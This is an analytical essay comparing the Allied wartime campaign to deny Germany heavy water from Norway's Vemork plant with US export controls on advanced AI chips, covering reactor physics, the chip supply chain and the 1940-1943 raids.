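# Denying a programme a scarce input: the wartime heavy-water campaign at Vemork and export controls on AI chips

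## The two inputs and why they are compared

Heavy water is water whose hydrogen is deuterium, the heavier stable form of hydrogen. At the start of the Second World War only one factory made it in industrial quantities, a Norsk Hydro plant at Vemork, near Rjukan in the mountains of southern Norway. German physicists needed several tons of heavy water for a nuclear reactor they were trying to build. Germany invaded Norway in April 1940 and took over the plant. Britain and the United States feared that the reactor would lead to an atomic bomb. Between November 1942 and February 1944, British, Norwegian and American forces mounted four operations against the plant and its shipments. No German reactor had worked by the time the war in Europe ended.

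An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic used in artificial intelligence. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, their manufacture is centred in Taiwan, and a few other firms supply the machines and parts that the factories need. Chinese AI developers want accelerators in very large numbers. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the most advanced accelerators and the equipment for making them, and it has negotiated controls with allies that are important chip-making countries, as *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) recounts. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) describes a choice still open in Washington between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them robustly.

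### Chain reactions, moderators and plutonium

In late 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in Berlin that a neutron, an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei, can split the nucleus of a uranium atom. Each split, or fission, releases roughly ten million times the energy of a typical chemical reaction. It also releases two or three neutrons, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. The chain reaction sustains itself if each fission causes, on average, at least one more, and physicists call a reactor in this state critical.

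Natural uranium is poor material for a chain reaction. About 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, which splits readily. The rest is uranium-238, which tends to absorb the fast neutrons from fission without splitting. One remedy is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235. But the two forms behave identically in chemical reactions, so any method has to rely on a very slight difference in mass, and in 1940 nobody had done it on a large scale. Werner Heisenberg, the German project's leading theorist, thought enriched uranium in ordinary water was the most reliable design. According to *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024), the cost of enrichment ruled it out.

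The other remedy is to slow the neutrons down. According to *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020), neutrons leave a fission at about 20 million metres per second. At a couple of thousand metres per second, the chance that a uranium-235 nucleus will split is over 200 times the chance that a uranium-238 nucleus will capture the neutron. Natural uranium contains about 140 uranium-238 nuclei for each uranium-235 nucleus, so a slow neutron is more likely to cause a fission than to be captured by uranium-238, by odds of about 1.4 to one. That margin is thin, so the material that slows the neutrons must absorb hardly any of them.

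The moderator is the material that slows the neutrons. Reactor builders spread separate pieces of uranium through it, so that a neutron leaving one piece loses speed in collisions with the moderator's nuclei before it meets uranium again. Light nuclei take the most energy from a neutron in each collision. Ordinary hydrogen would be ideal, but it also absorbs neutrons and turns into deuterium. Deuterium already has the extra neutron and does not easily absorb another. *An Early History of Heavy Water* (Waltham, 1998) lists only three practical moderators for natural uranium: heavy water, extremely pure graphite and beryllium. It rates heavy water as by far the best. The German project gave up on graphite early and settled on heavy water, and its physicists later estimated that one reactor would need four to five tons.

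A reactor's chain reaction is far too slow to explode like a bomb, but it produces plutonium, which alarmed the Allies. In a working reactor, uranium-238 captures some neutrons, and the resulting nuclei decay into plutonium, which splits about as readily as uranium-235. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemists can separate the two by ordinary chemical means, with no enrichment plant. The United States made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb this way. The physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker explored the same possibility in Germany, and by the spring of 1942, according to the Norwegian Industrial Workers Museum's *Four high-risk operations*, the link between heavy-water reactors and plutonium had persuaded the British that production at Vemork must stop. To get from heavy water to a weapon, Germany would still have needed a critical reactor, then a much larger one,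 then a chemical plant to extract the plutonium. As Reed notes, its scientists apparently did little work on the extraction.

### Accelerators and compute

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers called weights. To train one, a developer runs data through the network, measures how wrong the output is, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nearly all the work is multiplication and addition, and much of it can happen simultaneously. That suits graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers first designed to draw images and which do many small calculations at once. Researchers began training neural networks on GPUs around 2010 to 2012, and today's data-centre accelerators grew out of that practice. Compute usually means the amount of computing available to train, test or run AI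 models.

Large models need many accelerators because the computation is too big for one. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 25,000 GPUs and cites expert estimates that a single leading model could take millions by 2030. A job that occupies 25,000 chips for three months would take one chip more than six thousand years. After training, every copy of a model that answers users also needs chips to run on.

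Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute behind a model and its scores on standard tests. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, are more cautious. They treat compute as one of three technical inputs, beside data and algorithms, and point out that better algorithms get more out of the same chips and that some specialised systems do impressive things with little compute. They focus on chips because a government can count and withhold physical objects, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a data set and send it abroad. The chief executive of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, quoted in the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*, said that his company's difficulty had never been money but the bans on advanced chips.

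### Who compares chips with nuclear materials

Researchers mostly compare AI chips with the inputs to a nuclear weapon rather than the weapon itself. The loosest version of the comparison comes from public argument. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reports an interview from January 2026, when Washington was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 accelerator to China. In it, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called the idea "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". The comparison is loose because an accelerator is an input with many civilian uses, while a warhead is a finished weapon.

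In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare the production of nuclear material with the production of AI models. Mines and mills produce a uranium concentrate called yellowcake, which enrichment plants turn into fuel or, at higher levels of enrichment, bomb material. Factories turn raw materials into chips, which are then used to train models. Both processes are long and expensive, and both end in something with peaceful and harmful uses. Sastry and colleagues ask whether governments could track chips from the factory to the data centre much as inspectors track nuclear material from mine to plant, using serial numbers, visits and remote sensors. They find chips the easier case in one respect, because some steps in chip production depend on a single company, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods monitored by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of exporting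 states.

They acknowledge that the analogy breaks in places. Chips give off no radiation for a border post to detect. Anyone who obtains a trained model's weights can skip the cost of training, which has no nuclear parallel. A chip is also more like a centrifuge in an enrichment plant than the uranium inside it, because training works on data and the chip is the equipment that does the work.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, with licences, inspections and records of each chip's location. They have terrorists and small pariah states in mind, though their examples of smuggling include chips rerouted to China. For the great powers, they describe deterrence by sabotage, in which a state that sought dominance through AI would have to expect its rivals to disable the project before it was finished. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction,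 after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Vemork is a precedent for the sabotage but hardly for the deterrence, since the Allies were trying to eliminate the heavy water, not to change German intentions by threat.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Their precedents range from the secrecy of early fission research to the International Atomic Energy Agency. When they discuss supply, they rely mainly on the example of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that goes into a bomb. Critics reply that nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy and private companies lead its development. Hatz answers that a comparison can be worth making even when the cases differ, because finding out that a nuclear policy would fail for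 AI is itself a lesson. This is a fair defence of comparison, but it does not show that any particular lesson is true. Hatz also reports several authors' warning that history happened only once, so we cannot observe what would have happened otherwise.

Sources also disagree about whether chips are a security matter at all. In *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert*, Martin and Al-Waheidi (2026) interview Gregory Allen, who helped develop AI weapons at the Pentagon. He says advanced American chips in Chinese hands could threaten US military superiority. Wilkins (2026), in *Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips to China?*, sees the security argument as a cover for protecting America's economic position. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts export controls as a tool but rejects the assumption that chips are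 a permanent chokepoint.

### What heavy water adds

Heavy water is more like a chip than fissile material is, because it is part of the apparatus rather than the substance of the bomb. A reactor does not use up its moderator, just as training does not use up an accelerator. In 1944 and 1945, Heisenberg's group used the same ton and a half of heavy water in one experimental reactor after another. The objection that a chip is where the process happens, and not the material it works on, is therefore much weaker when the comparison is with heavy water. An input that lasts also accumulates, so whatever the denier fails to stop stays in use until it spoils, breaks or becomes obsolete.

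The heavy-water campaign is also a case of denial by force against an unwilling programme, and its outcome is known. In *The Race for Norwegian Heavy Water, 1940-1945* (Njølstad, Grimnes and colleagues, 1995), the historian Ole Kristian Grimnes suggests that the four operations were the first attempt to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons by military action. Historians can estimate how much heavy water reached Germany, and Allied officers dismantled the last German reactor. Nobody has comparable knowledge about chips. At a hearing on 3 December 2026, senators pressed Jensen Huang of Nvidia on how many of the company's chips might have reached China, and how. McGuire's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reviews the questions the hearing left unanswered.

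The outcome of the German nuclear programme is known, but how much the Vemork operations contributed to it is uncertain. Grimnes judges that they had only a modest effect on the programme. The Norwegian Industrial Workers Museum credits them with helping to deny Germany the heavy water it needed to start a chain reaction before the war ended. These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because Grimnes is assessing the whole programme, including the bomb, while the museum is assessing only the reactor.

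Heavy water is a worse match for chips than it looks, because a reactor needs a minimum amount of it to go critical. Half that amount allows some useful measurements but cannot run the reactor, whereas a developer with half the chips can train a smaller model, or take roughly twice as long to train the same one. Denying heavy water could therefore succeed completely, but denying chips probably could not unless it cut off nearly the whole supply. The Allies also needed to deny heavy water only until they had won the war, while the chip controls have no such end date.

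The two histories have reached different points:

| | Heavy water | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| The input starts to matter | 1939: physicists in Paris settle on heavy water as a moderator | 2010–2012: researchers begin training neural networks on GPUs |
| Denial begins | March 1940: France removes the whole Norwegian stock, 185 kg | 2022: Washington restricts exports of advanced chips to China |
| The programme gains access | April 1940: Germany invades Norway and takes over the plant | January 2026: Washington moves to allow sales of the H200 |
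| The struggle over supply | November 1942 to February 1944: four Allied operations | December 2026: the Senate holds a hearing on diverted chips |
| The end | April 1945: Allied troops capture the last German reactor, which never went critical | None yet |

The same questions apply to both cases: did denial slow the programme, by how much, and how long did the denial last? Heavy water and accelerators are both chokepoint inputs, meaning materials or machines that a programme needs and that very few suppliers can provide. Denial means keeping such an input from the programme, whether by purchase, law, sabotage or bombing. It can fail through leakage (supply gets through anyway), a substitute (the programme finds a different input or method that does the same job), or a second source (a new producer appears outside the denier's reach). The likelihood of each depends a good deal on why there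 were so few producers to begin with.

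## Why so few makers supplied heavy water and AI chips

Every lake and river contains heavy water, so no country could monopolise the raw material, but it is very dilute. A tonne of ordinary water holds about 150 grams, according to Grimnes's chapter in Njølstad and colleagues, and even that is not ready-made. About 0.015 per cent of natural hydrogen is deuterium, and nearly all of it occurs in molecules that combine one deuterium atom with one ordinary hydrogen atom. A producer therefore has to collect deuterium from a great deal of water. Heavy and ordinary water are also so alike that every method separates them only partly at each step, and the step has to be repeated many times.

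### How Vemork made heavy water

Vemork used electrolysis, which splits water into hydrogen and oxygen with an electric current. Light hydrogen comes off more readily than deuterium, so the water left in the cell becomes richer in deuterium as the current runs. The effect is strong enough that it misled deuterium's discoverers, Harold Urey's group at Columbia University, when they looked for it in 1931. Their hydrogen samples came from electrolysis, and much of the deuterium had stayed behind in the cell.

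A single cell could not enrich the water enough, so the plant ran its cells in a chain. Ordinary water entered the first group, the hydrogen went off to make fertiliser, and the remaining water, now slightly enriched, moved on to the next group. Further down the chain, the hydrogen contained too much deuterium to waste, so the plant burned it, condensed the resulting water vapour and fed the water back into the chain. Waltham describes hundreds of units that combined electrolysis, combustion and condensation. The final stage, which produced almost pure heavy water, took place in a small high-concentration plant in the cellar of the electrolysis building.

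### The enrichment sum

The separation factor, *a*, describes how much more readily light hydrogen comes off than deuterium. If *a* is 6, the proportion of deuterium in the escaping gas is about one-sixth of that in the water. Waltham says that factors of about six are easy to obtain and that factors twice as large are possible.

Suppose a cell holds a volume V of water, and a small fraction c of its hydrogen is deuterium. When a little of the water, dV, turns into gas, it carries off deuterium at the concentration c/a. The change in the cell's deuterium, d(cV), therefore equals (c/a)dV, which rearranges to dc/c = −(1 − 1/a)dV/V. Adding up these changes from start to finish gives

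V₀/V = (c/c₀)^(a/(a − 1))

where V₀ and c₀ are the volume and concentration at the start. The left-hand side is the number of litres that go in for each litre left at the end.

Going from 0.015 per cent to 10 per cent makes c/c₀ about 667. With a = 6 the exponent is 1.2, and 667 to the power of 1.2 is roughly 2,450. Waltham gives 2,700 litres, which fits a separation factor of about 5.6. The answer is very sensitive to the factor:

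| Separation factor | Litres of ordinary water for one litre at 10 per cent | Share of the deuterium kept |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17,200 | 4% |
| 6 | 2,450 | 27% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 55% |
| Perfect separation | 667 | 100% |

At a separation factor of six, nearly three-quarters of the deuterium leaves with the gas. A reactor also needs water far purer than 10 per cent. The formula assumes that deuterium is scarce, so it fails at high concentrations. An exact version, based on the ratio of deuterium to light hydrogen, gives nearly 40 litres of 10 per cent water for each litre at 99 per cent. A producer who threw away the gas at every stage would use close to 100,000 litres of ordinary water to make one litre of heavy water, which is why combustion chambers were used to recover deuterium from the gas.

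Waltham says one litre of 10 per cent heavy water takes 320 megawatt-hours of electricity, which is hard to reconcile with 2,700 litres of water. Splitting a litre of water in a two-volt cell takes about 6 kilowatt-hours, so 2,700 litres should need only about 16 megawatt-hours. Waltham's figure is closer to the electricity needed for a litre of almost pure heavy water, which by the calculation above is nearly 600 megawatt-hours if the gas is not recovered, and less if it is.

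By the same calculation, making a ton of heavy water a year with no recovery would take about 60 megawatts of continuous power, so a small plant was no use. Nobody would have built a plant that large in the 1930s to supply a few laboratories.

### A by-product of fertiliser

Norsk Hydro was already using electricity on that scale to make fertiliser. Its original process grew out of an accident in 1902, when the physicist Kristian Birkeland's electric cannon short-circuited during a test and he noticed that the arc had turned nitrogen from the air into nitrogen oxides, which can be made into fertiliser. In the late 1920s Norsk Hydro replaced the arc with the German Haber-Bosch process, which combines nitrogen with hydrogen to make ammonia. German factories got their hydrogen from coal or coke, but Norway had very little coal, so Norsk Hydro electrolysed water instead. By 1929 it had built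 the world's largest plant for this purpose at Vemork.

Grimnes calls the hydroelectric power there the cheapest in Europe. The Norwegian mountains have high waterfalls, as the Alps do, but they also have large lakes that engineers could use as reservoirs to keep the water flowing steadily all year. Few people lived nearby, so the company could dam rivers and flood land without paying much compensation.

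All this was in place before deuterium was discovered. Jomar Brun, who ran Norsk Hydro's hydrogen research, and Leif Tronstad, a scientist in Trondheim, later realised that the fertiliser works was already doing the most expensive part of heavy-water production. The company still had to build the later cells and the high-concentration plant. Waltham thinks this was a considerable gamble, because nobody knew how large the market would be. Biologists wanted heavy water as a tracer, physicists wanted it for neutron experiments, and some doctors hoped, wrongly, that it might treat cancer.

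Norsk Hydro shipped its first order, one litre of 0.43 per cent heavy water, to Birkbeck College in London in August 1934. By mid-November the plant had reached 95 per cent purity, and by January 1935 the company was selling heavy water more than 99 per cent pure at 10 kroner a gram, a tenth of the American price.

### How much Vemork produced

Waltham puts production before the German takeover at 20 litres a year, or about 22 kilograms, which cannot be right for the whole period. At that rate Vemork would have made only about 125 kilograms between the first order and March 1940. France removed 185 kilograms from the plant's stock that month, and the plant had also been supplying laboratories all along. Either output had risen well above 20 litres a year before the invasion, or the figure is too low.

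After the invasion, the chemical company I. G. Farben took control of Norsk Hydro. Waltham says the existing plant was soon making 1 ton of heavy water a year. Hydro's *1943*, a page of company history, gives 100 kilograms a month by the start of 1942, or 1.2 tons a year. The figures are close, but the company attributes the increase to new installations based on a German method, whereas Waltham refers to the existing plant.

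That method was probably catalytic exchange. When hydrogen gas and water meet over a catalyst, deuterium passes between them until the water holds three or four times as much as the gas. This lets the plant recover deuterium that would otherwise leave with the hydrogen. Waltham writes that the Germans made the Norwegians install an exchange plant at their own expense from 1941, but that it was still under construction at the end of 1942. If so, the exchange plant can hardly have contributed to output a year earlier, and most of the early increase must have come from electrolysis.

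The Germans wanted still more heavy water. At 100 kilograms a month, Vemork would have needed more than three years to produce the four to five tons that German physicists wanted for one reactor. Norsk Hydro's management protested, and in early 1943 the occupiers arrested its managing director, Bjarne Eriksen, and sent him to a concentration camp.

### The making of an accelerator

Vemork made heavy water from ordinary water at one site, whereas making an AI accelerator takes several companies. One firm designs it, another manufactures the main chip with machines from a third, and others supply the memory that goes beside it.

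The designer of an AI chip lays out the circuits and sells the finished product, but usually owns no factory. Nvidia is by far the largest designer. *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu about Nvidia's growing competition, gives it about 90 per cent of the accelerator market. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) gives it a little over 60 per cent of the computing power in AI chips, with Google and Amazon holding most of the rest. The figures probably differ because Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centres, so those chips add to the world's computing power but hardly count as sales in an open market.

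Buyers have some choice of AI chip designer. AMD sells a competing line, and its quarterly data-centre revenue more than doubled in a year to $6.7 billion. Google develops its chips with Broadcom, while Amazon's design subsidiary, Annapurna Labs, has help from Marvell and Alchip, according to *Methodology*, the research group Epoch AI's guide to its data on chip components. Huxiu cites a count of about 150 companies working on more than 200 AI chip designs. Nvidia nonetheless earns a margin of about 75 per cent on chips that sell for around $30,000 each. It releases a new design almost every year, has a large body of software built around its products, and has secured much of the best manufacturing capacity through a long partnership with its main supplier, TSMC.

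TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. It starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and builds circuits on it layer by layer. For each layer, a lithography machine prints a pattern with light, and other machines etch away or add material to match. A saw then cuts the wafer into separate chips, or dies. Each generation of this technology has a label such as "5-nanometre". Smaller numbers mean more advanced chips, though Sastry and colleagues point out that the number no longer matches the size of any actual feature.

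TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at 72.5 per cent, compared with 5.9 per cent for Samsung and 5.4 per cent for the Chinese foundry SMIC. These figures cover all chips, and TSMC's share of accelerators is almost certainly higher. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, which covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, traces the main dies in their accelerators to TSMC's 3- to 5-nanometre production lines.

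TSMC is no longer alone at the leading edge, however. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records that Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC. Neither has taken much of TSMC's business so far. A chip designer that wants to switch foundries needs one with spare capacity and acceptable costs, and usually has to rework its design for the new factory.

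The accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips placed close to the main die because slow delivery of data would hold back a processor that can do trillions of calculations a second. Three companies make nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50 per cent of HBM revenue, Samsung 33 per cent and Micron 18 per cent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026); the figures exceed 100 because of rounding.

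The ranking of the three makers is less stable than their number. SK Hynix had 64 per cent a year earlier and Samsung 15. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein that Samsung passed SK Hynix in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion of HBM revenue against $7.6 billion. The estimate is rough because Bernstein based it on South Korean export statistics.

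Packaging comes last. Ordinary packaging puts a chip in a case and connects it to a circuit board, but cannot fit enough connections between the main die and its memory. TSMC solves this with CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which mounts dies and memory stacks side by side on a shared base with very dense wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* calls CoWoS capacity a critical chokepoint and estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon take 80 to 85 per cent of it.

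A shortage at one of these steps can be temporary. Packaging was very tight in late 2024 and early 2025, then eased as TSMC expanded, and memory became the tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 to 63 per cent of the four designers' component spending between early 2024 and the end of 2025, while the main dies accounted for only 13 or 14 per cent. The dies are among the cheaper components even though making them requires a machine that only one company makes, so a component's share of spending is a poor guide to how hard it is to replace.

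The leading firms in this chain are American, Taiwanese or South Korean, except for two Chinese firms, SMIC and Huawei, which designs its own accelerators. The lithography machines come from the Netherlands.

### What makes an EUV machine hard to copy

A lithography machine uses light to project a shrunken pattern onto the wafer, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The best of them, called immersion machines, sharpen the image with a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres, and can print in one exposure what takes a DUV machine two, three or four. A modern chip can need more than 80 lithography steps, not counting these repeat exposures.

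*The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres for the American Enterprise Institute, puts the Dutch company ASML's market share at 100 per cent for EUV lithography machines and 90 per cent for immersion DUV machines. An EUV machine costs $150 million to $400 million.

The first obstacle is producing the light. No lamp gives out enough at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so a laser vaporises 50,000 droplets of tin every second, and the hot tin emits the light. Each droplet has to be in the right place when the laser fires, and the machine has to keep this up in a factory that runs day and night.

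Getting the light to the wafer is hard because almost every material absorbs it, including air and glass. The light therefore has to travel through a vacuum, and the machine steers it with a series of extremely precise mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror absorbs some of the light, so a weak source or a poor mirror means fewer wafers an hour. Errors in the mirrors' shape also distort the pattern. An imitator could solve each problem separately and still have a machine too slow or too inaccurate to justify its cost.

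An ASML extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine has more than 100,000 parts, which are not all made in one place. Cymer, in California, supplies light-source technology, for example. A rival would need to match a set of specialised suppliers, many of which have spent years adapting their products to ASML's machines. Sastry and colleagues say that EUV took several decades and billions of dollars to develop.

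Rivals lack the practical knowledge of how to make a lithography machine's parts, align them and keep them working together. People learn much of this only by building machines that fail. Secrecy about the basic principle matters little. Fedasiuk and Torres themselves say that the machines are not "black boxes" and that regulators understand how they work. Stressing how irreplaceable the machines are helps the American Enterprise Institute report's case for tighter controls, but Sastry and colleagues, who were asking a broader question about governing AI, describe the same monopoly.

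They also mention a dissenting view, that chipmakers could produce high-end chips without EUV, though considerably less efficiently. Chinese factories have already made some progress towards this by using repeated DUV exposures. ASML's EUV monopoly therefore covers the best way to print advanced chips but perhaps not the only way, so its near-monopoly in immersion DUV also matters.

### A cheap source and a source that is hard to copy

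Heavy water had a single industrial source in 1940 because Vemork was the cheapest place to make it and others had not built plants. The method was public, and Norsk Hydro produced water more than 99 per cent pure within five months of its first order. In Europe, only Norsk Hydro had a big enough electrolysis plant. Grimnes makes this claim without limiting it to Europe, but a fertiliser works at Trail in British Columbia was also electrolysing water on a large scale from 1930. Its owners had discussed making heavy water by the mid-1930s but had not gone ahead. When German chemists proposed a plant in Germany at the end of 1941, the army's weapons office stayed with Norwegian production because it cost less.

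EUV machines have a single source because nobody else has managed to make a commercial one. Money helps, but a rival cannot simply order the factory and wait for it to open. This difference matters most when the supply stops. A programme cut off from a cheap source now has a reason to build its own, and how long that takes depends mainly on construction, equipment and power. A programme cut off from EUV machines has the same reason to build, but it must also learn how to make them, and nobody can predict how long that will take.

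Prices support the distinction. Norsk Hydro sold heavy water at a tenth of the American price to a handful of laboratories, so its lack of competitors is very weak evidence that others could not have made it. ASML still has no competitor even though it charges hundreds of millions of dollars for a machine that the world's most profitable chip factories depend on, which is fairly good evidence that the machine is hard to make.

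It is not conclusive, because a newcomer that spent billions catching up might also find no customers. Only a few companies buy EUV machines, and they have little reason to risk a factory on an untested one. Denial removes this obstacle by giving the newcomer a home market that cannot buy from ASML. A newcomer also knows that EUV works, which ASML did not know for much of those decades. The time ASML took therefore does not predict how long a second maker would take, which could well be less.

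Heavy water was easy to make only for a country with electricity to spare. Germany could copy the process, but it lacked Norway's hydropower, and in wartime its electricity had other uses. One supplier's low costs can become a real barrier for a programme cut off from that supplier, if the next-best source costs more than the programme can or will pay.

The other steps in making an accelerator lie in between. TSMC relieved the packaging shortage by building more capacity, much as a second Vemork would have relieved a shortage of heavy water, but it was expanding a process it already knew. Samsung, also an established maker, doubled its share of HBM within a year. These cases show that firms with the know-how can increase supply quickly, but they are much weaker evidence of how quickly a new firm could enter.

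Heavy-water production was also easier to capture than chip production would be. When Germany took Vemork in 1940, it gained the power station, the cells and people who knew how to run them, and production rose. An invader who seized a lithography plant or a leading chip factory would still depend on parts and expertise from abroad. Even the DUV machines that Chinese companies have bought legally need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML's engineers often travel to China to do it.

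## How the Allies cut off Norwegian heavy water, 1940 to 1944

German troops captured Vemork in the spring of 1940, but French agents had removed its stock of heavy water a few weeks earlier. Over the next four years the Allies attacked the plant three times and its last large shipment once.

| Action | Deaths | What Germany lost | How soon supply recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1940: France removes the stock | None | 185 kg | About 18 months at the 1940 rate of output, less as output rose |
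| 19 November 1942: British glider raid | 41 soldiers and airmen | Nothing | No interruption |
| 28 February 1943: Norwegian sabotage | None | About 500 kg and the high-concentration cells | Equipment in 1½ to 2 months, production in about 5 (accounts differ) |
| 16 November 1943: American bombing | 21 Norwegians | Very little heavy-water equipment | Never: Germany ended production at Vemork |
| 20 February 1944: sinking of the ferry | 14 Norwegians, 4 German soldiers | At most half a ton, much of it very dilute | Never, though some barrels reached Berlin |

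### The loan to France

Germany tried to buy the stock first. In January 1940, while Norway was still neutral, I. G. Farben ordered 25 kilograms of heavy water, offered to buy everything Norsk Hydro had, and asked what a tenfold increase in production would cost. Norsk Hydro asked why the Germans wanted so much, got no clear answer and turned them down. The French nuclear scientist Bertrand Goldschmidt, in a chapter of Njølstad and colleagues, puts output at that time at 10 kilograms a month. That is more than five times Waltham's figure for the same period, and more consistent with a stock of 185 kilograms.

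In Paris, the physicist Frédéric Joliot hoped to build a reactor himself, and he persuaded the French government to seek Norway's heavy water. It sent Jacques Allier, an intelligence officer who had worked for the French bank that controlled Norsk Hydro. The company's general manager, Axel Aubert, lent Allier the whole stock free of charge. Aubert also promised France all the plant's future output if the first experiments went well, and said the Germans would shoot him for this if France lost the war. Allier booked seats on flights to both Amsterdam and Scotland. German fighters forced the Amsterdam plane to land at Hamburg, where a search found nothing. The heavy water went through Scotland and reached Paris on 18 March.

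When France fell in June, two of Joliot's colleagues, Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski, took the 26 cans to England on a British coal ship. Joliot stayed behind and told the Germans that the heavy water had been on another ship, which a mine had sunk. In Cambridge that December, Halban and Kowarski used the heavy water to show that a reactor running on natural uranium was possible. The French had therefore supplied Allied research as well as keeping the heavy water from Germany.

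The 185 kilograms were only about one twenty-fifth of what a reactor needed. Vemork would have needed 18 months to produce that much at its 1940 rate, but less than two months at the 100 kilograms a month it reached under German control. Removing the stock but leaving the plant intact therefore gained time only while production stayed low.

### The glider raid

According to Grimnes's chapter in Njølstad and colleagues, the British decided in April or May 1942 to try to stop production. In *Audacious Raids*, a talk based on British wartime files, Desplat (2020) dates the decision to July, when officials wrote in a report that destroying both the plant and its stock was a matter of the highest importance. The British probably decided in principle in the spring and gave the order to carry it out in July.

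The Special Operations Executive (SOE), the British organisation for sabotage in occupied countries, first sent four Norwegians as an advance party. They parachuted onto the Hardanger plateau on 18 October 1942 but came down a long trek from the landing site they were meant to mark. Claus Helberg, one of the four, describes the journey in *The Vemork Action* (Helberg, 1947). Each man could carry only half his share of the equipment at a time, so the party covered every stretch twice. The journey took them more than two weeks, though an experienced skier could have made it in about a day on good snow.

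British engineers would then land by glider, march to Vemork and blow up the plant. The planners thought 12 to 15 men were enough, but doubled the force in case one glider failed to arrive. On the night of 19 November, two Halifax bombers took off from Scotland, each towing a glider with 17 men aboard. The Norwegians on the ground heard an aircraft and lit their lamps, but cloud hid the lights. Both gliders and one of the bombers crashed. The crashes killed the bomber's crew of seven and some of the 34 men in the gliders. The Germans executed the rest under a new order to kill captured saboteurs without trial.

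Germany lost no heavy water in the raid, and the Germans learned the target from maps in one of the gliders. They searched every house in Rjukan, replaced the plant's Austrian guards with Germans, doubled the sentries, laid mines and installed floodlights. The four Norwegians escaped detection and stayed on the plateau, living first on oats and boiled moss and then on reindeer. Because they stayed and their radio kept working, the next attackers had a base and up-to-date reports.

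### The sabotage of February 1943

The second party was much smaller, with six Norwegians led by 22-year-old Joachim Rønneberg. They parachuted in during February 1943, waited out a storm for five days and joined the men already there. Nine of the combined group went to the plant while a radio operator stayed behind.

The saboteurs only had to destroy the high-concentration cells in the cellar of the electrolysis works, not the whole concrete building, which was seven storeys high and 100 metres long. The Germans had increased the number of these cells from nine to 18. Water from the earlier stages was useless to a reactor until it had passed through them. The explosive charges weighed about 4.5 kilograms, and the men had practised placing them on wooden models in Britain.

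The cellar was hard to reach. A gorge separated the plant from the main road, and guards held the only bridge. Local contacts said nobody could cross the gorge on foot and suggested mixing with the night shift on the bridge and killing the sentries. Rønneberg refused, because the Germans would probably have shot the Norwegian workers who saw it. A photograph showed a place where the slope looked easier. Helberg climbed down in daylight and found a way across. On the night of the attack, the party crossed the frozen river, followed a railway track to the fence and cut its way in. Two men crawled through a cable tunnel, a third broke a window, and they set the charges with 30-second fuses.

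Nobody died in the raid. The men wore British uniforms to protect local people from reprisals, and Waltham records none. The explosion was so muffled that one guard came out with a torch, looked around and went back inside. Five of the saboteurs reached Sweden on skis 18 days later, and the other four also got away.

Waltham and Desplat both report that Germany lost 500 kilograms of heavy water. Desplat's claim that this was everything the plant had produced under German supervision cannot be right. At 100 kilograms a month, Vemork would have made more than a ton since the start of 1942, and Heisenberg's group in Leipzig had used 140 kilograms in an experiment that spring. The 500 kilograms were more likely the stock still at the plant. They amounted to five months' production, or about four if output was four kilograms a day, the Nuclear Museum's figure for the end of 1941.

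SOE expected the damage to stop the plant for eight to twelve months. It recovered sooner, though sources disagree about how soon:

- Grimnes has the high-concentration plant out of action for one and a half to two months and production stopped for five.
- The documentary PBS NOVA's *Hitler's Sunken Secret* (2005) has the plant working again within three months.
- Desplat has it repaired and producing by August 1943, between five and six months after the attack.
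- Waltham writes only that the repair was quick.

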